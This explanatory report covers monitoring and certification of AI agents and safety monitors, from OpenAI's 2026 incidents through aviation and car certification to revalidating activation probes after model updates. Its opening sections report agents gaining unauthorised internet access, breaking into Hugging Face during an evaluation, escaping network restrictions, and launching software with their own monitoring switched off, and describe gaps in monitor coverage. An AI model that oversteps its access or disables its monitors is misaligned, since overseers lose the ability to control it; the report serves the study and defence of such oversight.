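Better coverage alone might not have prevented the breach. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and gaining internet access it should not have had. On 27 June, a conventional security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to a cybersecurity evaluation. The on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response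 did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

### The changes of August 2026

OpenAI announced wider monitoring and stricter response rules in August. None of the figures it gave measured how well the new system worked in live use.

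| Subject | What OpenAI announced | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and of all tool use by the newer Astra | Requirement |
| Alerts | An alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system surfaces concerning activity | Target |
| Response | For the most serious alerts, staff pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | Rule for staff, without figures on compliance |
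| Cost | About 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models | Estimate, which varies widely by workload |
| Automatic shutdown | Evaluations end if nobody responds to an alert | In development |
| Effect | The new system would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI's own test on past data |

In June, staff were unsure about an alarm and let the run continue. Under the new response rule, they need evidence that the alarm is false before they may do so. As a result, a false alarm that takes more than half an hour to investigate will interrupt a legitimate experiment.

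The 20% overhead applies only to the workloads that OpenAI monitors. If those used half of its computing power, monitoring would add 10% to the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI has not disclosed what share they use, and that the company says it won't pass the cost on to customers. The overhead is far above the roughly 1% that Anthropic estimates for its chatbot classifiers, probably because OpenAI's monitors follow long sequences of actions instead of judging single exchanges.

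### The expanded system

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a four-layer cascade. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews the monitored agent's recent work. An investigative agent then examines suspicious cases and can read the monitored agent's full history. For sensitive workloads, an automated investigation also compares that history with network records before it alerts a person.

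NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the system also sends the later layers a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. OpenAI can use this sample to estimate what the probes miss. If the later layers found three real problems in the sample, the best estimate for all unflagged activity would be 3 / 0.05 = 60 problems. The estimate would leave out any problem that the later layers also missed. Major training runs and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go directly to the reviewing model.

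OpenAI replayed the recorded July activity through the expanded system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before the breach. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself on an incident it had already studied in detail. Staff also did not stop a run in June, and the replay can't show that they would have stopped this one.

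### From alarm to shutdown

In September, a model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were confused about whether it should have. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* puts the manual shutdown about two and a half hours later. If this was one of the most serious alerts, the August rule called for a pause within half an hour unless staff could show that the alarm was false.

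In November OpenAI introduced a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives 35 seconds as the longest time between a decision to stop a job and the end of the model's output. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A researcher's program requests an ID for the job.
2. It sends the ID with every request to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
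3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to continue.
4. To stop the job, a person or a monitor tells Control Room to withdraw that permission.

If Control Room fails, the engine refuses all requests. OpenAI placed the check in the engine because researchers often change their programs, while the engine's code is more uniform. The research program may keep running after a stop, but it gets no further output from the model. A script the agent has already started could therefore continue.

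Control Room shortens only the last step. In September, most of the delay came after a person began reviewing the alert, and a faster switch would not by itself have resolved the confusion. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for the system and no figures on how often it has stopped jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms.

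OpenAI also plans to check major training runs and internal Codex traffic at least every 30 minutes, including during long tasks. Even if it meets every target, 30 minutes could pass before a check, another 30 before an alert and another 30 before a decision, so with 35 seconds for the shutdown, stopping an agent could take about an hour and a half. That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took more than 30 hours to get from their test environment into Hugging Face, but it is much too slow for an agent that can delete a database in one minute. Actions like that still need a gate on tool calls.

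### Finding the workloads without a monitor

OpenAI's figure of 99.9% covered only internal coding agents in standard setups. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, examined how much of the company's total internal agent activity had a monitor as of 21 July. They work for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, and had access to OpenAI's code and staff for three weeks. Their estimate was roughly 75% to 94%, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). That left roughly 6% to 25% unmonitored, at least 60 times the 0.1% that OpenAI had reported for coding agents alone.

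Coverage has since grown. According to Diario TI's Spanish-language article *OpenAI*, OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning, evaluations and tool use for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It monitors most workloads for other models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. The remaining workloads could still contain a gap like the one in July.

Agents can also create new gaps in monitoring. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports several cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off. Checking coverage against a list of the workloads that engineers meant to connect would miss this software. A more reliable check compares a record of the jobs that received model output with a record of the jobs whose activity reached the monitor. Any job that appears only in the first record ran without a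 monitor. Control Room's job IDs could make this comparison easier.

OpenAI could replay the July incident only because it had kept records of the agents' activity. For each alarm, a team should store the agent's conversation and actions, the versions of the model and monitor, the score, and the reviewer's decision and reason. It should also store the times of the action, alarm, decision and shutdown so that it can check whether it meets a 30-minute target. These records can contain private messages. In OpenAI's March system, people saw only the sessions that the monitor flagged as problematic.

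### How many reviewers a monitor needs

If each reviewer works 35 hours a week, the number needed to get through the alarms is

reviewers = alarms per day × minutes per review × 7 / (60 × 35)

Suppose a company's agents trigger 48 alarms a day and each takes 15 minutes to review. That is 12 hours of work a day, for which the formula gives 2.4 reviewers, so three people seem to be enough.

But three people can't cover every night and weekend. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes five people working 35 hours each (168 / 35 = 4.8). The company would need all five even with only one alarm a day.

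A 30-minute deadline raises the number of people needed again. One alarm arrives every half hour on average, and one reviewer can finish two in that time. But if alarms arrive at random and independently, three or more will arrive in about 8% of half-hours, or nearly four times a day. Two reviewers can finish four alarms in half an hour, so they would be overloaded only about once every six days. Keeping two on duty would require ten people. Real alarms often cluster because one fault can trigger many of them, so even ten people might sometimes miss the deadline.

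OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts in five months come to about seven a day. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take less than two hours a day, so the number of staff would depend on the need to have someone on duty around the clock. The chatbot in the earlier false-alarm example, with 5,000 alarms a day, would need 250 reviewers. If an automated check dismissed 99% of those alarms, the remaining 50 would be close to the workload in this example. The company would also have to check a sample of the dismissed alarms for real ones.

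## Certifying a monitor and reusing the evidence for it

An operator learns how well a monitor works in service from its alarms and response times, but aviation authorities and car makers want evidence before the product is in use. A team can often reuse part of that evidence for the next aircraft or car, but it rarely gets an approval for the monitor that applies everywhere.

### Why authorities certify products

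Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) define certification in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* as written assurance from a third party that a product, process or service conforms to specified requirements. That third party would have little to assess in a monitor alone, because whether the monitor is safe depends on the system it runs on. For example, a geofence alarm that triggers 42 m from the boundary is safe only if the drone can stop within that distance.

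Authorities therefore approve the product, and the monitor's evidence becomes part of the product's file. For example, an aircraft operating system could not get the FAA's usual equipment approval, because the FAA ties that approval to an avionics function and its hardware (Aviation Today, *Reusable Software Components*, 2005). *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) describes a similar practice for cars. A new vehicle model must conform to national and international rules, but its equipment is not certified separately.

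In the EU's middle risk category for drones, an operator even needs authorisation for each particular operation, based on a risk assessment.

### DO-178C and the qualification of tools

DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software. According to the FAA's *AC 20-115D*, it contains objectives, activities for meeting them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met. Applicants may propose another method, but most use this one. The worst effect of a failure determines the software's level, from A for catastrophic effects to D for minor ones. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, and level D software 26.

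Much of the evidence comes from engineers tracing each requirement to a more detailed one, then to code and tests. For level A, they also have to show that the tests exercise the program's logic thoroughly. For example, if a monitor raises an alarm when another aircraft is near and getting nearer, they can show that each condition affects the alarm by testing the monitor with both conditions true, with only the first true, and with only the second true.

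Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, explains that engineers must qualify a tool under a companion standard, DO-330, if they use it to meet a DO-178C objective and nobody verifies its output. Qualification levels run from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A code generator for level A software needs TQL-1 because it could insert an error into the aircraft, while TQL-5 is often enough for a test program, which can only overlook an error. An evaluation harness would probably be treated as a test program if a team used its results as DO-178C evidence.

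Developers of a monitor generator such as Copilot can therefore either qualify the generator or verify every monitor it produces. CopilotVerifier automates that verification, but the authority would probably want the verifier qualified, since the developers rely on its result. The verifier would need a lower qualification level than the generator because it can't introduce an error into the aircraft.

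In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) proposes a similar rule for tools that use AI. Such a tool may not need qualification if somebody independently verifies all its output. A language model that grades safety tests would need qualification if nobody checked its grades.

### The FAA's route for reusable software

Before 2004 a supplier had two ways to reuse evidence in a new aircraft system. It could submit all its data again, or trace them back to an earlier approval and argue that they were still valid. FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004) added a route that works across company boundaries:

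1. For each DO-178B objective (DO-178B was the standard's previous version), the supplier states whether it seeks full, partial or no credit. It also lists its assumptions and the work that remains for the integrator, the company that builds the component into a system.
2. An integrator uses the component in a real certification project. The FAA writes an acceptance letter only after it has approved the product or equipment.
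3. Later integrators may reuse the unchanged component within the letter's limits. The FAA does not review the component's data again unless a concern arises about safety, installation or performance.

Full credit for an objective means the integrator has nothing left to do for it. If the integrator has to run even one more test, the credit is partial, however exact the supplier's instructions are. If the integrator breaks an assumption, for example by changing the compiler options, it gets no credit for the objectives that depend on that assumption. Integrators also typically repeat the timing and memory analyses and the integration tests on their own computer.

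The flight chart supplier Jeppesen (2009) received such a letter for software that displays its charts in other companies' navigation systems. The FAA still lists the circular beside its DO-178C guidance in *Software & Airborne Electronic Hardware*.

A research laboratory can't get an acceptance letter by itself, because the first acceptance requires a certification project. It needs a partner willing to pay more than later users, since the FAA expects the first applicant to spend the most on making the component reusable.

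### The safety element out of context

Car makers use ISO 26262, a voluntary standard for the safety of electronics and software in road vehicles. It lets a supplier develop a "safety element out of context", which is a component not designed for a particular vehicle. The supplier assumes what the vehicle will require of the component, how serious a failure would be and what the surrounding system will provide. It develops and tests the component on those assumptions, then hands over the assumptions along with the evidence.

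The integrator must then confirm each assumption for its own vehicle. If one is false, the vehicle or the component has to change, and the engineers analyse which evidence the change affects.

This route is easier for a laboratory to take than the FAA's because it doesn't require a vehicle project at the start. But no authority issues a letter that later integrators can rely on, so each car maker has to judge the supplier's evidence itself.

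### A monitor for detect-and-avoid

In 2024 Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues from the German Aerospace Center, the CISPA research centre and Volocopter examined how a monitor in an air taxi could meet DO-178C. Their paper, *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, uses the example of a detect-and-avoid system, which warns of other aircraft and can steer away from them.

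Many aircraft broadcast their own position by radio. A faulty transmitter can send a wrong position, and an attacker can fake an aircraft. The detect-and-avoid system is therefore allowed to issue a warning or steer automatically only after a second sensor has confirmed the position. Until then, it can give at most a caution.

The monitor performs the confirmation, which requires, among other things, that the two sources agree on distance to within 0.25 nautical miles and on altitude to within 200 feet, with measurements no more than 250 milliseconds apart. It repeats the check at least every ten seconds. Two aircraft closing at 600 knots, the highest closing speed the rules assume, get about 3.1 km nearer in that time.

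When a check fails, the monitor restricts the alerting function, for example by blocking warnings or allowing only horizontal manoeuvres. Under ASTM's runtime assurance standard, a system should have a separate recovery function, but Torens and colleagues argue that reduced output can replace it wherever that is safe. This is reasonable in their case because the system supports a pilot who can see other aircraft. In an air taxi without a pilot, blocking the warnings could remove the last protection against a collision.

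### Does generated code meet the standard?

The engineers wrote the monitor's detailed requirements in RTLola and generated code from them in the programming language Rust. Each requirement has an identification number, which the compiler copies into the code. Torens and colleagues review 16 DO-178C objectives and conclude that automatic compilation ensures compliance with several of them.

That conclusion depends on the compiler being correct, and they leave qualifying it to future work. Under the route they chose, people have to review and test the generated code like any other code.

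Errors in the printed example show why they should. At distances above 14 nautical miles, the error in bearing (the direction to the other aircraft) must not exceed 0.8 degrees. Under the printed specification, this requirement is met when the error is greater than 0.8 degrees. The specification also calculates the distance in metres, although the limits are in nautical miles. In the Rust code, missing brackets change the formula for the bearing error, so the code does not match the specification.

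These may be mistakes in an example shortened for print. But a reviewer who only followed the ID numbers from requirement to code would miss all three. DO-178C has a separate objective that detailed requirements must comply with the higher-level ones, and it isn't among the 16.

### Moving the monitor to another aircraft

Suppose a corrected version of this monitor works in an air taxi, and a company wants to install it in a cargo drone. The drone is hypothetical, but the limits are the ones Torens and colleagues report from the detect-and-avoid standard.

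| Assumption | Cargo drone | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft flies at no more than 200 knots and other traffic at no more than 400 | 200 knots, same traffic | Yes |
| Both aircraft's positions are accurate to 185 m in 95% of cases | Same receiver and traffic | Yes |
| The second sensor's distance error is at most 69 m | Same sensor | Yes |
| Broadcast positions are at most 0.6 seconds old when the monitor uses them | Up to 1.2 seconds, because of a slower data link | No |
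| The compiler and its options stay the same | Same | Yes |

At 600 knots, a delay of 0.6 seconds adds an error of 185 m, and a delay of 1.2 seconds adds 370 m. The standard combines this with the errors in the table, 77 m for the delay in the aircraft's own position and 145 m for other processing:

air taxi: √(185² + 185² + 69² + 77² + 185² + 145²) ≈ 367 m

cargo drone: √(185² + 185² + 69² + 77² + 370² + 145²) ≈ 487 m

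The limits on bearing error follow from the 367 m. For an aircraft 2 nautical miles (3,704 m) away, the limit is

arctan(367 / (3,704 − 367)) ≈ 6.3°

The same formula gives 8.6° for 487 m. If the company keeps the limit at 6.3°, the monitor may reject correct positions and block warnings about real aircraft. Raising the limit to 8.6° would break the standard's rule and let more false positions through.

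The company could speed up the data link, or estimate each aircraft's current position from its last reported position and speed. Either change requires new timing measurements and integration tests. The estimate also requires tests with turning aircraft, because it assumes that aircraft fly straight.

The review of the monitor's requirements and the tests of its logic remain valid because neither the code nor the compiler has changed. The company would have had to test the monitor on the drone's own computer even if every assumption had held.

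### What changes when the monitor is learned

An engineer can check the number or version in each row of that table. A learned monitor also depends on the new product's data resembling its training data, which is much harder to check.

In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, NASA's Goodloe attributes the difficulty to the lack of a specification. Developers may have gigabytes of bird pictures, but nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture show a hummingbird. Without such a specification, engineers can't derive tests from requirements or show that the program does nothing unintended.

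Code coverage also loses its meaning for neural networks. The three tests of the nearby-aircraft alarm covered its logic because the logic was in the code. A neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds, so a few inputs may run all of it. Engineers can instead count how many of the network's units their tests activate, but Goodloe considers high coverage of this kind easy to achieve and not very meaningful.

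Engineers can specify some properties of a learned model. One is that a small change to an image must not change its label:

if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ, then N(x) = N(x₀)

Here x₀ is the original image, x is the changed one, δ is the largest change considered, and N(x) is the label the network gives. A proof of this property would show that the label is stable near x₀, but the label could still be wrong. Existing proof methods also work well only on small examples.

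Goodloe recommends concentrating on problems that engineers can specify, such as collision avoidance. That is sound advice for aircraft, but it leaves out monitors for harmful text, because nobody has fully specified what counts as harmful.

Because the training data partly replace the specification, a certifier has to examine them too. EASA asks how developers selected and labelled the data, whether the data represent the conditions of use, and how the operator will detect drift. A team that transfers a learned monitor can reuse its training records, but it has to show that the data represent the new conditions.

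A learned monitor in a car can also miss a pedestrian when nothing has failed. ISO 26262 deals with failures, so a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers functions that work as built but don't cope with the situation. Delseny and colleagues describe the standard's example of an automatic braking system, in which engineers estimate from field data how often rear-end collisions happen without the system, then calculate how much driving data they need to show that it does better. If the baseline were one collision per million kilometres, they would need about three million kilometres without a collision to show this with 95% confidence. A car maker that mounts the camera at a different height might have to collect much of this data again.

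### New standards in late 2026

In 2021 Tambon and colleagues found no certification method for software with learned components. Several organisations have since worked on one:

| Document | Covers | Status | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | AI that assists people or works with them | Published March 2024 | No, guidance |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds advanced automation and reinforcement learning | Draft of June 2026 | No |
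| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposal of November 2025 | No |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Development and assurance of aircraft systems with machine learning | Draft | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI safety in road vehicles | Published December 2024 | No, voluntary |

The comment period for Proposed Issue 03 ended on 12 August 2026, according to EASA (2026). Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA also planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply its general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

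SAE and EUROCAE, an American and a European standards body, are jointly writing ARP6983/ED-324. In August 2025, their slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. After publication, the FAA and EASA would still need to recognize it before applicants could rely on it as DO-178C users do now.

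A team that plans to certify a learned monitor can use the drafts to decide which records to keep, but it should agree directly with the authority on its evidence. Keeping records of how people chose and labelled the data is especially urgent because they are hard to reconstruct later.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is already law, but most of its duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Under the July 2026 amendment, they start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring. For AI in products that EU safety law regulates, such as lifts, they start on 2 August 2028.

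The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, has to supply:

- a risk assessment that it keeps up to date, with tests against measures and thresholds it chose in advance
- an account of its data, including whether they suit the place and setting in which people will use the system
- technical documentation with dated and signed test reports
- automatic logs of the system's operation
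- instructions that state the system's accuracy and limits and how people can oversee it
- evidence that it is accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose.

The provider then carries out a conformity assessment, in some cases with an outside body, and signs a declaration.

The main limit on reusing evidence is the duty to use data that fits the setting where the monitor will operate. A bank that takes over a monitor tested on English conversations can't simply submit the same test results for customers who write in Polish. If the monitor comes from another company, the bank and the supplier must agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide. Laboratories that publish a monitor under an open-source licence are generally exempt from this requirement, so the bank would have to produce any missing evidence itself.

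The Act applies to aircraft and cars indirectly, through the rules for those products. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

### Modular assurance cases

Engineers often draw an assurance case as a tree. The main claim is at the top, arguments divide it into smaller claims, and each branch ends in evidence such as a test report.

In a modular assurance case, each supplier argues for its own component and states which claims others must support. For the cargo drone, the monitor's supplier would claim that the monitor confirms positions correctly if they are no more than 0.6 seconds old. The drone's manufacturer would have to show that the positions meet that limit. With the slower data link it can't, so the claim that the drone avoids other aircraft is no longer supported, but the supplier's module remains valid.

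Engineers can use the method to identify what to redo after a transfer if they have written down the assumptions. They also need an argument that rules out conflicts like the one between the bank's privacy filter and payment monitor.

### Safety cases for frontier models

AI companies and government institutes have adopted the idea for the most capable models, usually under the name "safety case". Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that much of this work uses the name without following the method. Such work justifies safety cases by their record in other industries, but that justification fails if the practices behind the record are missing.

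Feakins and colleagues object most strongly to safety cases that begin when a model is ready for release. Such a case amounts to a claim that the developer tested the model and found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine maker has to show that it made careful decisions throughout the design, and tests such as firing birds into the engine are only one part of its argument. Feakins and colleagues want a model's safety case to start with the model's hazards and cover training, release and use.

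They also find gaps in the arguments themselves. One published template goes straight from evidence to the claim that a model poses no risk of new cyberattacks, without explaining why that evidence is sufficient. Developers also haven't agreed on which harms to cover. One framework covers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and it is unclear who should set such a limit. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that writing safety cases harms a developer's judgement and that the effort should go into collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a properly made safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development.

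Their criticism of safety cases that cover only the released product is convincing, and the incidents of July 2026 support it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so such a case would have come too late.

Feakins and colleagues' objection to dividing a safety case into parts, such as a separate case for pretraining, is weaker. Aircraft engineers also divide cases, and Feakins and colleagues accept that safety cases analyse both components and whole systems. But the parts are less stable in a case for a frontier model. A claim that a monitor catches 90% of sabotage attempts depends on the model it watches, and further training may make the claim false. In the cargo drone, by contrast, the monitor's logic did not depend on the data link.

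Their own sample case covers two hazards, deception and help with weapons of mass destruction, and follows each from development to use. Its evidence comes from published research instead of one company's records. The case shows how to organise an argument, but nobody has tested whether such a case would lead a developer to stop an unsafe model.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs. These would address part of the criticism, because the safety argument would start before the model is finished. They could still leave gaps if each run had its own case and nobody connected it to the later evaluations and the release.

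A safety case that relied on OpenAI's monitors in July would have rested on a false assumption, because the monitors did not run on the evaluations that led to the breach. A useful case would need evidence that every workload it covers is sending data to the monitor.

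## Revalidating after the model, the site or the use changes

Certification evidence describes a product at one point in time. Later, a supplier may update the host model, a company may install the system at another site, or people may use it for something new. Revalidation means gathering new evidence that a monitor still works after such a change.

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to answer patients' messages. An activation probe uses the model's internal states to detect possible emergencies and sends those messages to a nurse. The hospital receives 2,000 messages a day, ten of which describe emergencies.

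| Evidence | Host model updated | New site or population | New use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of the monitor's code | Still valid if the code is unchanged | Still valid on the same computers | Still valid on the same computers |
| Labelled test messages | Still valid | Still valid, but local cases are missing | Labels may be wrong for the new purpose |
| Error rates | Measure again | Measure again on local messages | Measure again |
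| Threshold | Check, and reset if needed | Reset on local messages | Decide again what each kind of error costs |
| Safety argument | Review claims that depend on the model | Review claims about patients and staff | Write a new one |

A new use is easy to overlook because nobody has to install anything. If nurses start asking the assistant about drug doses, the emergency probe may miss dangerous questions that don't resemble emergencies.

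### Why a probe is tied to one set of weights

A probe's weights fit one model's activations, and the same positions in another model may represent something else. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* transferred ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and the same number of activations per layer. The probes did no better than chance.

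An updated version of the same model usually stays closer to the original, but a small movement can still ruin the threshold. Suppose an update adds the same list of numbers, d, to the activations of every message. A probe with weights w then gives

new score = w·(x + d) = w·x + w·d

Every score moves by the same amount, so the messages stay in the same order and the AUROC doesn't change, but the share of messages above the threshold does. If the scores of harmless messages follow a normal curve and 1% of these messages raise an alarm, raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations increases that share to about 15%.

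A text monitor takes text as input, so it can run alongside any host model. If it reads only patients' messages, an update to the host can't change how it classifies a given message. A monitor that reads the model's replies needs its error rates measured again after the update.

### Measurements after real updates

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models for four tasks and tested them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. The tests covered 2,520 combinations, including six layers and five training runs per probe. After quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, the AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of combinations. After fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller dataset, it fell that far in 43% to 54%, depending on the method. About one in seven fine-tuned combinations ended with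 an AUROC below 0.70.

The frequency of the large drop varied by task, from 8% of combinations for probes related to refusals to 57% for probes for personal information. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in 42 tests. The information was usually still in the activations, but the old probes no longer decoded it correctly.

Tsatsos (2026) found much smaller losses in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. He trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, and then used them on chat and reasoning models built from those bases. The direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless requests had turned by 17° to 35°. If a turn of angle θ were the only change, a probe would keep cos θ of the separation between the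 two groups, or 82% at 35°. In the reasoning models it kept 88% to 98%, and across all the tests the AUROC never fell by more than 0.015. But the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded alarming, so a good AUROC was again a poor guide to the number of false alarms.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept it fixed through 16 public model updates, two of which they tested on a second dataset. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests that started from a base model. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by less than 0.006.

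Few companies deploy a base model, so the four upgrades from one chat model version to the next are more relevant:

| Upgrade | False alarms after the upgrade, relative to before | Harmful prompts caught, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 times | 73.8%, 36.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1 | 2.25 times | 77.3%, 83.9% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5 | 1.03 times | 74.3%, 69.7% |
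| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.17 times | 73.2%, 74.1% |

The Mistral upgrade is the most worrying. In the hospital, false alarms would fall from about 20 a day to one, which staff might welcome, but the probe would miss half of the emergencies it used to catch. Duan's AUROC criteria would not have flagged this upgrade or any of the other 17 tests.

Shire and Kim also fine-tuned a Mistral model themselves and found a much smaller drop in AUROC than Duan did. They can't explain the difference. Part of it may arise because Duan tested fixed layers, including some that a developer might never choose, whereas Shire and Kim, like Tsatsos, selected the layers that worked best before the update. All these models have 2 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the percentages are a reason for a team to test its own probe rather than a forecast of how it will perform.

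### Can developers repair a probe or make it portable?

One possible repair is realignment, in which developers run the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model, fit a formula that converts the new activations into the old ones, and apply the old probe to the result. Duan reports that this repaired all 111 combinations that needed it. The test was lenient, because a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or raised the AUROC above 0.70, but the probes for personal information recovered almost completely.

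Realigning a probe doesn't reliably correct its threshold. In Shire and Kim's tests, the false positive rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with one fitting method and in 13 with another. Developers who realign a probe therefore still have to measure its false positive rate.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* describes probes that are meant to transfer even between unrelated models. Each model processes the same 300 to 600 reference examples, called anchors. The probe's inputs are the angles between a new text's activations and each anchor's activations, so they have the same meaning in every model. On average, transferred probes kept at least 85% of the above-chance AUROC they achieved on their original model.

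That average includes some failures. On BeaverTails, a collection of safety prompts, the AUROC was 0.95 on the same model and 0.86 on other models from the original group. It fell to 0.63 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.58 on GPT-OSS-20B, both from outside the group, though these two models gave so few unsafe replies that both estimates are uncertain. An anchored probe could give a team a starting point on a new model, but the team would have to test it on that model before relying on it.

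### A revalidation procedure

Suppose the supplier of the hospital's model announces a new version. The hospital could proceed as follows:

1. **Record the change.** The record lists the old and new versions of the model, its settings and the text that the product adds to each prompt. In three of Shire and Kim's updates the prompt format changed along with the weights, and the researchers couldn't separate the two effects.
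2. **Check it against the contract.** If the monitor's error rates are guaranteed only for a named model version, the guarantee lapses. For a new site, the hospital would also compare languages, message lengths and load.
3. **Run a fixed regression set.** This is a set of stored cases that the hospital runs after every change, say 1,000 harmless messages and 200 emergencies. Ten false alarms would match the 1% target. The 200 emergencies would easily reveal a fall in detection from 74% to 37%, but perhaps not one from 74% to 70%.
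4. **Run in shadow on new traffic.** The new version processes live messages while the old one still serves patients. Two weeks would give 28,000 messages and about 140 emergencies.
5. **Reset the threshold.** The hospital scores recent harmless messages with the new model and picks the threshold that flags 1% of them. It then runs the 200 emergencies again.
6. **Release in stages.** The new version first handles 5% of messages. The hospital decides beforehand which results would stop the release.
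7. **Keep a way back.** The hospital stores the old model, probe and threshold as one package, since restoring the old probe alone would pair it with the wrong model.

Resetting the threshold takes little effort and needs no new labels, but it controls only false alarms. In the nine tests for which Shire and Kim report it, the false positive rate returned to within 2% of its target on stored prompts. In the case where false alarms had reached 15%, the reset probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, down from 39.6% before the update. If the hospital cannot accept such a loss, it has to tolerate more false alarms or train a new probe.

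The messages used to reset the threshold have to be correctly labelled as harmless and come from the site where the monitor is used. With 1,000 messages, the ten highest scores determine the threshold, so ten emergencies mislabelled as harmless could push it above the score of every ordinary message. Shire and Kim also cite a study in which resetting the threshold failed when the harmless examples came from a different population.

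A staged release reveals some problems much sooner than others. At 5% of traffic, the hospital would learn within days whether nurses can handle the alarms, but it would see only one emergency every two days, so measuring missed emergencies would take months. The hospital may also be unable to return to the old model if the supplier withdraws it. It would then need another fallback, such as sending all messages to staff and accepting slower replies.

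### The Epic sepsis alarm

Hospitals learned how a change of site can affect an alarm, in their case one that monitors patients rather than an AI system. Epic, a US maker of hospital record software, sold a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it despite little independent evidence of its accuracy.

In 2021 Wong and colleagues published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, based on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the threshold they studied, it raised alarms for 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case.

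In 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had revised the model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and recommended training it on each hospital's own data before use. An order for antibiotics often means a doctor already suspects an infection, so an alarm based on it may come too late to help. A hospital that adopts the revised model still has to test it locally, because training on local data doesn't guarantee good results.

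### Silent trials in hospitals

A silent trial is a shadow deployment in a hospital. Clinicians don't see the software's output, and researchers later compare its alarms with what happened to the patients.

Hospitals can count missed cases more easily than chatbot companies can. Patients with sepsis usually receive a diagnosis, so researchers can find many of the cases the alarm missed without reading every record. They still need enough patients for a precise estimate. If 7% of 1,000 patients have sepsis and the alarm catches a third of those 70, the 95% margin of error on that share is about 11 percentage points.

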